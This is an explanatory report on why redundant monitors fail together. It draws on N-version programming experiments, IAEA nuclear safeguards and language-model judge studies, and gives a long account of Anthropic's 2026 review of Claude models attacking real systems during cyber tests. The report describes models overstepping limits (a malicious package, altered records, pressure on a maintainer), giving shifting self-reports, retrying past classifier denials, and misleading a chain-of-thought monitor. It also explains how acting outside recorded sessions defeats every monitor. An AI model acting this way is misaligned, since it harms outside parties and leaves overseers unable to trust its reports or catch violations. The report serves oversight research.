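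Earlier experiments could not settle whether separately written programs fail independently, because some of them had treated an output as correct whenever two versions agreed and so would have missed a mistake common to both. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a direct test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote 18, all from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted each program only after it had passed its own set of 200 random tests.

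They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a separate, heavily tested "gold" program. Any discrepancy counted as a failure. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

However, the failures were far from independent. More than one program failed on 1,255 of the million inputs, while about 127 such inputs would be expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. At least three programs failed together on 704 inputs, where fewer than one would be expected, and eight programs failed together on two inputs.

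In one pair of programs, the one from Virginia failed 2,297 times and the one from Irvine failed 936 times. They failed together on 325 inputs, although about two would be expected if their failures were independent. The correlation between their failures is only about 0.22. When failures are rare, the product of the two rates is so small that even a weak correlation accounts for nearly all the joint failures.

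About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Programs written at separate locations still shared faults, and the program by the student with the most experience of such systems shared several with others. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Neither mistake came from an ambiguity in the specification.

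The experiment used students, small programs and a single problem, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. Despite its limited sample, the experiment shows that separate development doesn't guarantee independence, because one clear counterexample is enough. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may bring less reliability than independence predicts, not that it is useless.

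Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when a system must almost never fail, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions of its software fail independently. They also argue that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to replace an experiment. The question has become practical again because language models write programs so cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many programs written to the same specification.

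### Hard inputs and deliberate diversity

The Eckhardt–Lee model explains how teams that never communicate can still fail together. It gives every input *x* a difficulty *θ*(*x*), the chance that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on it. Two separate teams then both fail on that input with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

chance that both fail = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

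The covariance term is now the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Separate teams will therefore almost always fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if no team copies another.

The same model applies to monitors. Suppose a type of monitor misses 5% of ordinary violations and 55% of hard ones, and that one violation in ten is hard. Each monitor then misses 10% of violations overall. Two monitors of this type, trained separately, both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25%. That is close to the 3.5% for two indicators when some violations leave no trace. But a third monitor would reduce the share missed by all monitors to 1.7%, because each added monitor has another chance to catch a hard violation, while none can catch a violation that leaves no trace.

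The Littlewood–Miller model extends this to teams that use different methods. Method A has difficulty *θ*ᴀ(*x*) and method B has *θ*ʙ(*x*), and

chance that both fail = (average of *θ*ᴀ) × (average of *θ*ʙ) + covariance of *θ*ᴀ and *θ*ʙ.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two different monitors can do better together than if their misses were independent. If the tenth of violations that are hard for method A are ordinary for method B, and vice versa, a pair with one monitor of each type misses only 0.75% of violations. This is lower than the rate under independence because each monitor performs best on the violations that the other is most likely to miss.

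Using different methods does not guarantee this. If the same violations are hard for both methods to detect, the covariance is as large as the variance was before. For any input, however, 2*θ*ᴀ*θ*ʙ is at most *θ*ᴀ² + *θ*ʙ², so a mixed pair misses no more than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If method B is much worse everywhere, two monitors of type A may still miss fewer violations than the mixed pair.

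The two models apply to different ways of spending a monitoring budget. One is to train the same monitor again with a different random start. This is like hiring another team, and variation in how hard violations are to detect limits the gain. The other is to add a check on network logs to a monitor that reads transcripts. This changes which violations are hard to detect.

### Material accounts, seals, cameras and swipes

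Nuclear inspectors also have to deal with plant operators, or the states behind them, that may want the measures to fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, which it calls *safeguards* work.

Material accounting is the basic measure. The operator takes the last inventory, adds what has arrived since, subtracts what has left and compares the result with a physical count. The difference is the *material unaccounted for*. It is rarely exactly zero because every measurement has some error, so inspectors check whether it is larger than that error would explain.

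The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* describes two ways to cheat this system, which require different checks. In the first, a thief removes material and lets it appear as an ordinary measurement loss. If the standard error is 2 kilograms and the alarm threshold is three times that, a removal of 4 kilograms would trigger the alarm only about 16% of the time. In the second, the thief leaves the missing material listed in the books. The books then balance perfectly, and inspectors can find the theft only by measuring the containers.

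Seals and cameras cover the time between inspections. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, but inspectors also have to examine the container and the wire, because somebody could cut through the container wall and leave the seal intact. Cameras photograph storage areas often enough to capture any item being moved at least twice. They are useless if the lights fail, whereas a seal keeps its evidence until an inspector arrives.

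Inspectors can use environmental samples to detect activities that took place before any inspector arrived. They wipe a surface with a clean cotton cloth, and a laboratory looks for particles of uranium or plutonium about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The composition of these particles can reveal activities that the operator never declared. But the cloth can also carry contamination from another site, so inspectors first take a sample from their own hands and clothing.

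#### Two devices with no common failure

Where material is difficult to measure again, the IAEA often uses two devices at once. Its 2001 glossary requires the pair to cover every plausible path for removing material. The devices must also be functionally independent and "not subject to a common tampering or failure mode". Two different types of seal would qualify, as would a seal and a camera. A 2011 IAEA manual adds surveillance with two kinds of equipment based on different techniques. The shorter entry in the 2022 glossary keeps the paired devices but omits the condition about common failures.

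The 2001 glossary treats backup separately. A second camera of the same kind helps if the first breaks down, but one power cut or one way of fooling the lens could defeat both. Both arrangements use two devices, but only pairing the camera with a different kind of sensor addresses their tendency to fail together.

When a seal and a camera monitor the same material, the result is acceptable only if both devices worked as specified, both confirmed the operator's declarations and neither showed signs of tampering. A broken seal therefore requires follow-up even if the camera recorded nothing, although it doesn't prove that anybody took material. Inspectors measure the material again to find out whether any is missing. Drayer, Sonnier and colleagues, in *Redundant and independent containment and surveillance systems*, studied how such pairs could make remeasurement less frequent, which is valuable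 when the material is sealed deep in storage.

The requirement is useful for AI monitoring because it starts from the ways an agent could exceed its authority instead of from the monitors. For each way, an operator can list the indicators that would show it and then look for anything that would disable all of them. The operator can also see whether several monitors all cover the same one and leave another uncovered.

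#### Iraq after 1991

A set of measures can satisfy that requirement at every site it covers and still miss a weapons programme. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the material and facilities that states had declared. The agency could assess whether a declaration was correct but not whether it was complete (Carnegie Endowment, 2012).

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider access to Iraq. Inspectors visited several sites at short notice in June and July 1991. At two of them, Iraqi officials refused entry and removed material, and photographs strengthened the suspicion that it came from uranium enrichment. The team concluded that Iraq had been pursuing an undeclared enrichment programme, according to the IAEA's report of that year. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq's declaration of April 1991 had listed only the nuclear material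 it had already declared under safeguards, and left out much larger amounts.

This could happen even while the accounts, seals and cameras at declared sites all worked and correctly showed that the declared material was in place. Their agreement was evidence about those sites but almost none about the rest of the country, and better seals or more varied cameras would not have changed that. In the earlier formula, the floor was the share of the programme that inspectors could not see, which could approach 100% for a secret programme.

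States and the IAEA responded by broadening the evidence available to inspectors. The Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved as a model in 1997, gives inspectors more information about a state's nuclear activities and access to more places. Environmental sampling serves the same purpose, because a particle can reveal work that is missing from the accounts. An inspector interviewed by PNNL, a US national laboratory, said another lesson from Iraq was that inspectors must also look for undeclared material at declared locations.

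All of these measures still depend on access. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) reported that, after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the country's enriched uranium. Inspectors had visited none of the seven facilities that were hit and some of the 13 that were not. Inspections, seal checks and swipe samples are very different techniques, but inspectors cannot use any of them in a building they cannot enter.

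An AI company's monitors can fail together if they all read the sessions in its own records. If an agent opens a second session outside those records, every monitor can correctly report that the recorded sessions show no problems. Evidence of the action's effects, such as another company's server logs or a complaint from someone whose account the agent used, doesn't depend on the same records.

### Shared errors among language models

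Many monitors are language models, so an operator might hope that models from different companies make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and the other from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

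When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which offered ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Two models tested on Helm, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

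Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Models with the same architecture agreed about 8 points more often on Hugging Face. These differences are small compared with the overall level of agreement. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even after allowing for company and architecture. An operator who replaces two weak monitors with two strong ones may therefore get fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may be common to both monitors.

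Random choice is a generous baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would tend to choose the same ones. This is the Eckhardt–Lee effect again, and these shared errors are harmful whatever their cause.

These figures cannot be used directly in the formula for joint misses, because they measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. If the only possible verdicts are "violation" and "no violation", two monitors that are wrong about the same case always agree, so the measure would be 100% for every pair. Kim and colleagues' results are good evidence that language models share misconceptions, but the joint miss rate of two monitors has to be measured separately.

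#### Similar models as judges

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, work with a measure that comes closer. They start from *error consistency*, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often independent models of the same accuracy would be:

error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (1 − expected overlap).

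Two monitors that are each 90% accurate and err independently are both right or both wrong on 82% of cases. If they instead err together on 5.5% of cases, that figure rises to 91%, and their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For two equally accurate monitors with yes-or-no verdicts, error consistency always equals the correlation *ρ* in the formula for joint misses, so an operator can calculate it on a set of known violations and use it there.

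Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), instead counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability each model gives to each option rather than only its first choice. Zero means that two models agree as much as independent models with the same accuracies would, and a positive value means that they agree more.

They used CAPA to study language models as judges. Thirty-nine models answered 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The first set of answers showed how accurate each model was and how similar it was to each judge. Nine judges then marked the second set right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

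Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen's 41%. Accurate models tend to resemble an accurate judge, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Similarity and marks still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

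Kim and colleagues found that a judge that relied on its own answers overrated most models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. It underrated stronger models, because it could not recognise right answers to questions it would have got wrong.

Both results are relevant to a monitor's relationship with the agent as well as with other monitors. If an agent misreads the limit of its authority, a similar model monitoring it may make the same mistake and approve the action, without either model concealing anything. The evidence for this is indirect because the judges were marking exam answers, not looking for broken rules.

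Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. The models in both studies are more than a year old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones, but the trend gives no reason to expect newer models to be more independent. More recently, Zanolini studied payment approvals in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026). A rule that counted independent sources of evidence instead of votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% and was equally safe.

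### Obtaining different failure modes

Adding a weak indicator can help more than adding a strong one if the strong one tends to miss the same violations as the indicator already in use. Suppose the first indicator misses 10% of violations. Adding another that misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves 5.5% undetected. Adding one that misses 30%, but independently of the first, leaves only 3%. If both pairs raise equally many false alarms, the second pair is better, but an operator who judged each indicator by its own accuracy would choose the first pair.

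Indicators are usually least likely to fail together when they rely on different evidence. A transcript monitor and a chain-of-thought monitor both read text that the agent wrote, so a persuasive justification may mislead both. A network log kept by a separate machine does not contain that justification. The operator has to trace each indicator to its source, because two dashboards with different names may draw on the same logging service, and a fault in that service would make both unreliable.

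Changing the model family is easier, since it may only require a second supplier. Judging by Kim and colleagues' figures, this helps a little but leaves most of the shared error. Replacing one of the language models with something other than a language model makes a bigger difference. For example, a program that compares a payment with an approved limit does not share a language model's misconceptions. Its author may still have misunderstood the rule, though, and two programs that implement the same misunderstanding will fail together, as the students' programs did.

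Having separate organisations run the monitors protects against failures that originate in one of them. A company may misconfigure all its monitors, give one administrator control of every log, or have a commercial reason to read ambiguous cases leniently. A customer or outside auditor who keeps independent records is less exposed to those failures, but the independence has to extend to the data. The IAEA uses some instruments that belong to the plant operator, including a network of 142 neutron detectors in a plutonium plant, and adds measures to confirm that the readings are genuine. An auditor who receives a company's logs without such a check can interpret them independently but still relies on the company's evidence.

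Indicators can also work at different times. A classifier may check a command before it runs, a reviewer may check the logs for its effects that night, and someone may revisit the stored record a month later, after a user's complaint or with a better monitor. An outage that disables the first check won't necessarily affect the others. Running the same monitor again on the same transcript removes only the random part of its error.

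None of these differences guarantees a low correlation between misses, so the operator still has to count joint misses. If two monitors each miss 10% of violations, they should both miss about two of 200 known cases if their misses are independent, and about 11 if the correlation is 0.5. A test of that size is usually enough to distinguish the two. It cannot measure the floor unless the test set includes violations that leave no trace, which testers are least likely to have collected.

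## Four Anthropic incidents examined with several methods

In 2026 Anthropic had to work out why several of its Claude models had entered real organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, applies several kinds of evidence to the same events, so it shows what each adds. It also corrects the company's July explanation, which relied on the models' own statements.

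### What happened

All four incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. In these tests, a model had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
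| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into one outside system and later stopped | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and altered user records | Real, but part of the exercise |
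| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise |

The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs of the same test, so there were seven runs in all. Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 incident last and examined it only briefly. The model had tried to abandon the task when its target became unreachable, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried seven more times.

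These incidents happened during evaluations, so they are only indirect evidence about deployed systems. The models were told to attack something but not which systems were in scope. They also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. However, Mythos 5 tried to leave its restricted workspace in 59% of runs on simulated programming tasks unrelated to hacking. The researchers had made those tasks impossible to complete any other way, so the figure does not show how often this would happen in ordinary work.

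### Reading the chain of thought

Anthropic's researchers started with the models' actions and the reasoning written before each one. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, even after it had reached the real internet. It once noted that a website's bot protection looked real, and that uploading its package to the real site would be a genuine and unacceptable attack. It then decided that the internet was probably simulated and carried on.

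To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, the researchers gave each result it had received to a fresh instance of the same model, without the rest of the transcript. The fresh instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its original reasoning, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address whether it was real in the remaining 27%.

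This comparison is good evidence that Mythos 5 was able to notice where it was. But the gap probably overstates its bias, because the fresh instances were answering a direct question and had not read that there was no internet access. The original model had read this and correctly recognised its starting environment as simulated, so it had some reason to interpret an ambiguous result the same way. This reason became weaker as the evidence accumulated, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested its assumption.

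The internal research model ran tests and wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning about them. It labelled 31% of the evidence as real, whereas fresh instances judging each item alone labelled 66% as real. When researchers replayed this period, the model wrongly concluded in 75% of replays that the internet was simulated, so its original mistake was not unusual.

Anthropic acknowledges that models do not always write down everything that influences them. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raises the concern that the company's models may learn to produce acceptable explanations if training rewards reasoning for looking good. Deliberate misconduct may then look like an honest mistake.

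### Asking follow-up questions

The researchers also cut each transcript at chosen points, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's answers. This shows what the model would probably have answered if somebody had interrupted it.

Mythos 5's answers varied so much with timing that an operator who asked only once could have got almost any result. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was near zero when the model published the package, at about the 1,400th. The share rose again to about 40% after a later *compaction*, in which a summary replaces the older part of a long transcript.

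Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. It did so in 27% of these answers, compared with 13% under normal conditions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses its concerns when it communicates with people, though it does not consider the effect large. The promise of privacy might also have produced some of the extra admissions by implying that there was something to confess.

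When Mythos 5 admitted that harm was possible, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and claimed that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. The contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of what the model believed, but they don't show which ones are false.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it had authorisation. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that the authorisation did not. This shows that Opus 4.7 could apply the rule once somebody raised it. But the question was leading, so the concession is weak evidence that the model had known it was breaking the rule.

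Statements about future conduct were no more reliable. The internal research model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed if its target were real. In 210 of those 225, it then continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

### Resampling edited transcripts

A chain of thought and an answer to a question are both text that the model writes about itself. *Resampling* instead tests what changes the model's actions. Researchers return to a point in the transcript, edit the evidence and let the model continue from there many times. A language model then grades whether each continuation includes the harmful action.

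If Mythos 5 had acted because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence against that belief should have made it stop. The researchers tested this just before the model committed to uploading the package. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. At an earlier point, the model acted outside the exercise in 74% to 89% of continuations, and neither evidence that the system was real nor evidence that it was fake had a significant effect.

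These results are strong evidence that an honest mistake doesn't explain everything. But a model can mention that a target may be real and still consider it unlikely, so the researchers also inserted a line stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to upload it. It apparently stopped only when it was nearly certain the host was real, whereas a careful agent would stop at a serious possibility of harming someone.

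Reminders became less effective within a few turns. When a message restating the limits of the task came immediately before the next action, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time. When three of its own turns came in between, it stopped 40% of the time. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity gives it a kind of momentum, and found the same pattern in the internal research model and Opus 4.7.

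For Opus 4.7, authorisation mattered more than reality:

| Evidence added to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Continuations that acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record of a years-old business | 67% |
| Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading data |
| Operator's message prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more proof changed little. A written limit would probably have prevented the attack. Mythos 5 might have needed a reminder of the limits at every step.

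Resampling also made the internal research model look less cautious than its transcript suggested. In the original run, the model recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A reviewer with only the original transcript could not have known that stopping was so unusual. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have needed about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely.

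This method also has weaknesses. The edited transcripts still contain the model's earlier misconduct, which may encourage more of it, and in the longer replays another Claude model invented the responses of outside systems. The graders are also language models, and Anthropic's staff could not check every verdict. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader that is equally harsh under both conditions leaves most of the difference intact. This reasoning supports the comparison of Mythos 5's actions with and without added evidence more strongly than the comparison of 1% with 79%, because those two figures come from different procedures.

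### Looking inside the models

Anthropic used two interpretability tools to compare the models' text with their activations. A *natural language autoencoder* turns activations into a description in ordinary language. The *template lens* measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

The template lens and the autoencoder both gave faint signs of doubt in Mythos 5 when its reasoning described the environment as simulated. The lens showed raised levels for words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in the text, against 8.2% in comparable text. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated a real environment for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the reasoning explicitly called it simulated. To judge the 19%, researchers would need to know how often these descriptions indicate a real environment when it is actually simulated.

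The autoencoder's descriptions can contain made-up details, and even accurate ones may be ambiguous. In 103 of 2,430 answers that denied harm (about 4%), it repeatedly described Mythos 5 as rationalising. But Mythos 5 was writing an argument for continuing, so the autoencoder may only have been describing that text.

The researchers found the same signal in 10 of the 210 answers where the internal research model promised to stop but continued. They found it in none of the answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This control is more convincing the more such answers it covers. If it covered only the other 15 of the 225 answers, a signal that appears in 5% of answers would be absent from all 15 about half the time by chance.

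Anthropic regards the interpretability results as inconclusive on their own. It trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But these are reliable only if the model's account of why it acted is accurate and honest, which was in doubt. Resampling does not depend on the model's account, although its results are more sensitive to technical choices.

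### Why the July explanation failed

On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour. The models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The main evidence for this belief was that the models repeatedly stated it.

The newsletter thezvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

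By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its view. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment supplied the evidence. Fresh instances showed that Mythos 5 could recognise most of the signs it had dismissed. Its stated belief changed depending on when and how somebody asked. Resampling showed that a large change in what it wrote about the target had little effect on what it did.

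The resampling result was the strongest evidence against the July explanation. A model could sincerely misread evidence and give inconsistent answers, but its actions should still change when its belief does. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The evidence does not show that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. An operator can usually decide whether an action broke a limit without settling what the model believed. The reason for the action matters more when choosing a remedy, because better isolation from the internet would have prevented these attacks but would not have corrected a tendency to explain away warnings.

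### Which monitors would have caught them

Anthropic then ran several monitors on the three main incidents. The percentages in the table are shares of actions, except those for the cyber classifiers, which are shares of turns.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live blocking monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cyber classifiers | Caught (over 40%) | Caught (over 40%) | Caught (over 40%) |
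| Auto-mode classifier | Caught (66%) | Mostly missed (7%) | Caught (55%) |
| Offline monitor with the chain of thought | Missed (about 1%) | Caught | Caught (about 50%) |

The live blocking monitors stop a run when a model tries to leave its restricted environment. Anthropic built them after the incidents and reports that they catch these behaviours "reliably", but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. A monitor's success on the cases that prompted it is weak evidence of how well it will handle new ones, unless someone also tests it on later cases, as Dubey did with his checks.

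The cyber classifiers' perfect result is also less impressive than it looks. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise, so they would presumably have stopped a model that stayed within the exercise too. Even when the researchers scored only the models' actions, the classifiers flagged many turns before any model had reached the public internet. They are meant to prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks, and are useful for that, but they cannot distinguish an authorised practice attack from an unauthorised real one. Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much.

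The auto-mode classifier comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It checks proposed actions before they run, and an agent can try something else if an action is denied. After three denials in a row, a person must decide whether to approve the action. If denials were random, a 66% denial rate would produce three in a row after about seven actions on average. At 7%, it would take about 3,100 actions, more than twice the length of the internal research model's transcript. Anthropic suggests the classifier blocked so few actions in that case because its instructions allow the intended activities of such exercises, and the attack looked like one.

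In limited replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after auto mode blocked it. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions again and was blocked again. Its workarounds were simple, and Anthropic did not test enough to determine how often they would succeed.

#### With and without the reasoning

The offline monitor reads transcripts after the event. Claude Opus 4.8 examines them first, and a second stage filters what it flags. Anthropic designed the monitor mainly to detect catastrophic sabotage, but also relies on it to find unusually reckless actions.

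When the monitor could see Mythos 5's chain of thought, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had claimed in its reasoning that everything was simulated, so the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the user's messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect for the internal research model. The monitor caught that incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm the model was causing. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. The actions alone may not have shown that anyone was harmed.

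Neither version alone would therefore have caught all three incidents. An alarm raised when either version flagged a session would have caught them all, because each version caught what the other missed, as in the favourable case of the Littlewood–Miller model. The two versions use the same language model and mostly the same transcript, so choosing what a monitor may read can matter as much as choosing a different monitor.

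The combination would also produce more false alarms, and Anthropic does not report how often either version flags harmless sessions. Without that rate, even the 1% is hard to interpret. Mythos 5's transcript contained nearly 1,900 actions, so 1% would be about 19 flags if the test covered them all. Those flags could be a clear warning if harmless sessions almost never receive one, or noise if they regularly receive several. Anthropic judged that its monitor would probably have missed the incident.

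Three incidents are also too few to rank the monitors. A monitor that caught only 37% of such incidents would catch all three about 5% of the time, even if the incidents were independent. They probably were not, because they came from tests with the same builder and similar instructions. The individual failures are more informative than the totals, because a single case can show that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor.

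### Checks by other organisations

The UK's AI Security Institute investigated a separate incident with Mythos 5, in a test that deliberately gave the model internet access. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed. The institute found that Mythos 5 continued after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people unrelated to the test.

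That finding weakens a reassuring result from Anthropic's September assessment, in which an unambiguous statement stopped the original attack. The situations and wording differed, so the results do not strictly contradict each other, but an operator cannot assume that telling Mythos 5 the truth will make it stop. In its own analysis of the later incident, published in October, Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models, so the problem seems to depend strongly on the model as well as the situation.

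METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, has also examined Anthropic's safeguards. Diario TI (2026) attributes the 1% and 50% flag rates to METR, but Anthropic had already published them in September from its own test. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions. The review therefore did not independently replicate the monitor test.

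A fuller investigation by METR covers all four incidents. Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is separate from this investigation and concerns the company's use of AI in its own research.

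## Estimating error rates without a perfect reference

Anthropic could test its monitors on the 2026 incidents because its researchers already knew what the models had done. An operator watching ordinary traffic doesn't know which sessions contain violations, and even its best reviewers make mistakes. The operator can still estimate how many violations its monitors miss, but each method relies on an assumption in place of known answers, and a wrong assumption can change the estimate severalfold.

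### Correcting a flag rate

Suppose a monitor flags 1.2% of sessions, and the operator knows that it has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If *p* is the share of sessions flagged and *θ* is the true violation rate, then

*p* = sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*),

because every flag is either a violation caught or a compliant session wrongly flagged. Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct disease rates for errors in the test:

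*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In this example it gives 0.002 ÷ 0.89, or about 0.22%, less than a fifth of the flag rate.

The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity is 98.8%, false alarms account for all the flags and the estimate is zero. A specificity of 99.2% gives an estimate of 0.45%, and 98.5% gives a negative estimate. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, which concerns antibody surveys, replaces negative estimates with zero. This avoids an impossible answer but hides a sign that the assumed specificity may be wrong. The sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 80% only raises the estimate from 0.22% to 0.25%.

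The correction also depends on how well the monitor separates the two kinds of session. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails when a test is as likely to be positive for true cases as for others, because the denominator is then zero. When the denominator is close to zero, small errors in the flag rate cause large errors in the estimate. When Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini as a monitor, it missed 36% of violations and wrongly flagged 32% of acceptable cases. The denominator would be 0.32, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate would shift the estimate by about three percentage points.

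An operator usually estimates the two error rates from a *calibration set*, a collection of cases that people have already judged. Suppose the set contains 100 violations and 1,000 compliant sessions, and the monitor has flagged 1.2% of a million other sessions. Uncertainty about the flag rate and about the sensitivity each contributes about 0.01 percentage points to the standard error of the estimated violation rate. Uncertainty about the specificity contributes 0.35 points, which is more than the estimated rate. To reduce that to 0.05 points, the operator would need about 50,000 compliant sessions. When violations are rare, most of the calibration effort should therefore go into compliant sessions.

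### Language models as judges

Researchers have applied the same formula to language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of the calibration set, and a method for deciding how many cases of each kind that set should include. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives how the corrected rate varies by chance, assuming that the calibration cases are independent of the cases being scored.

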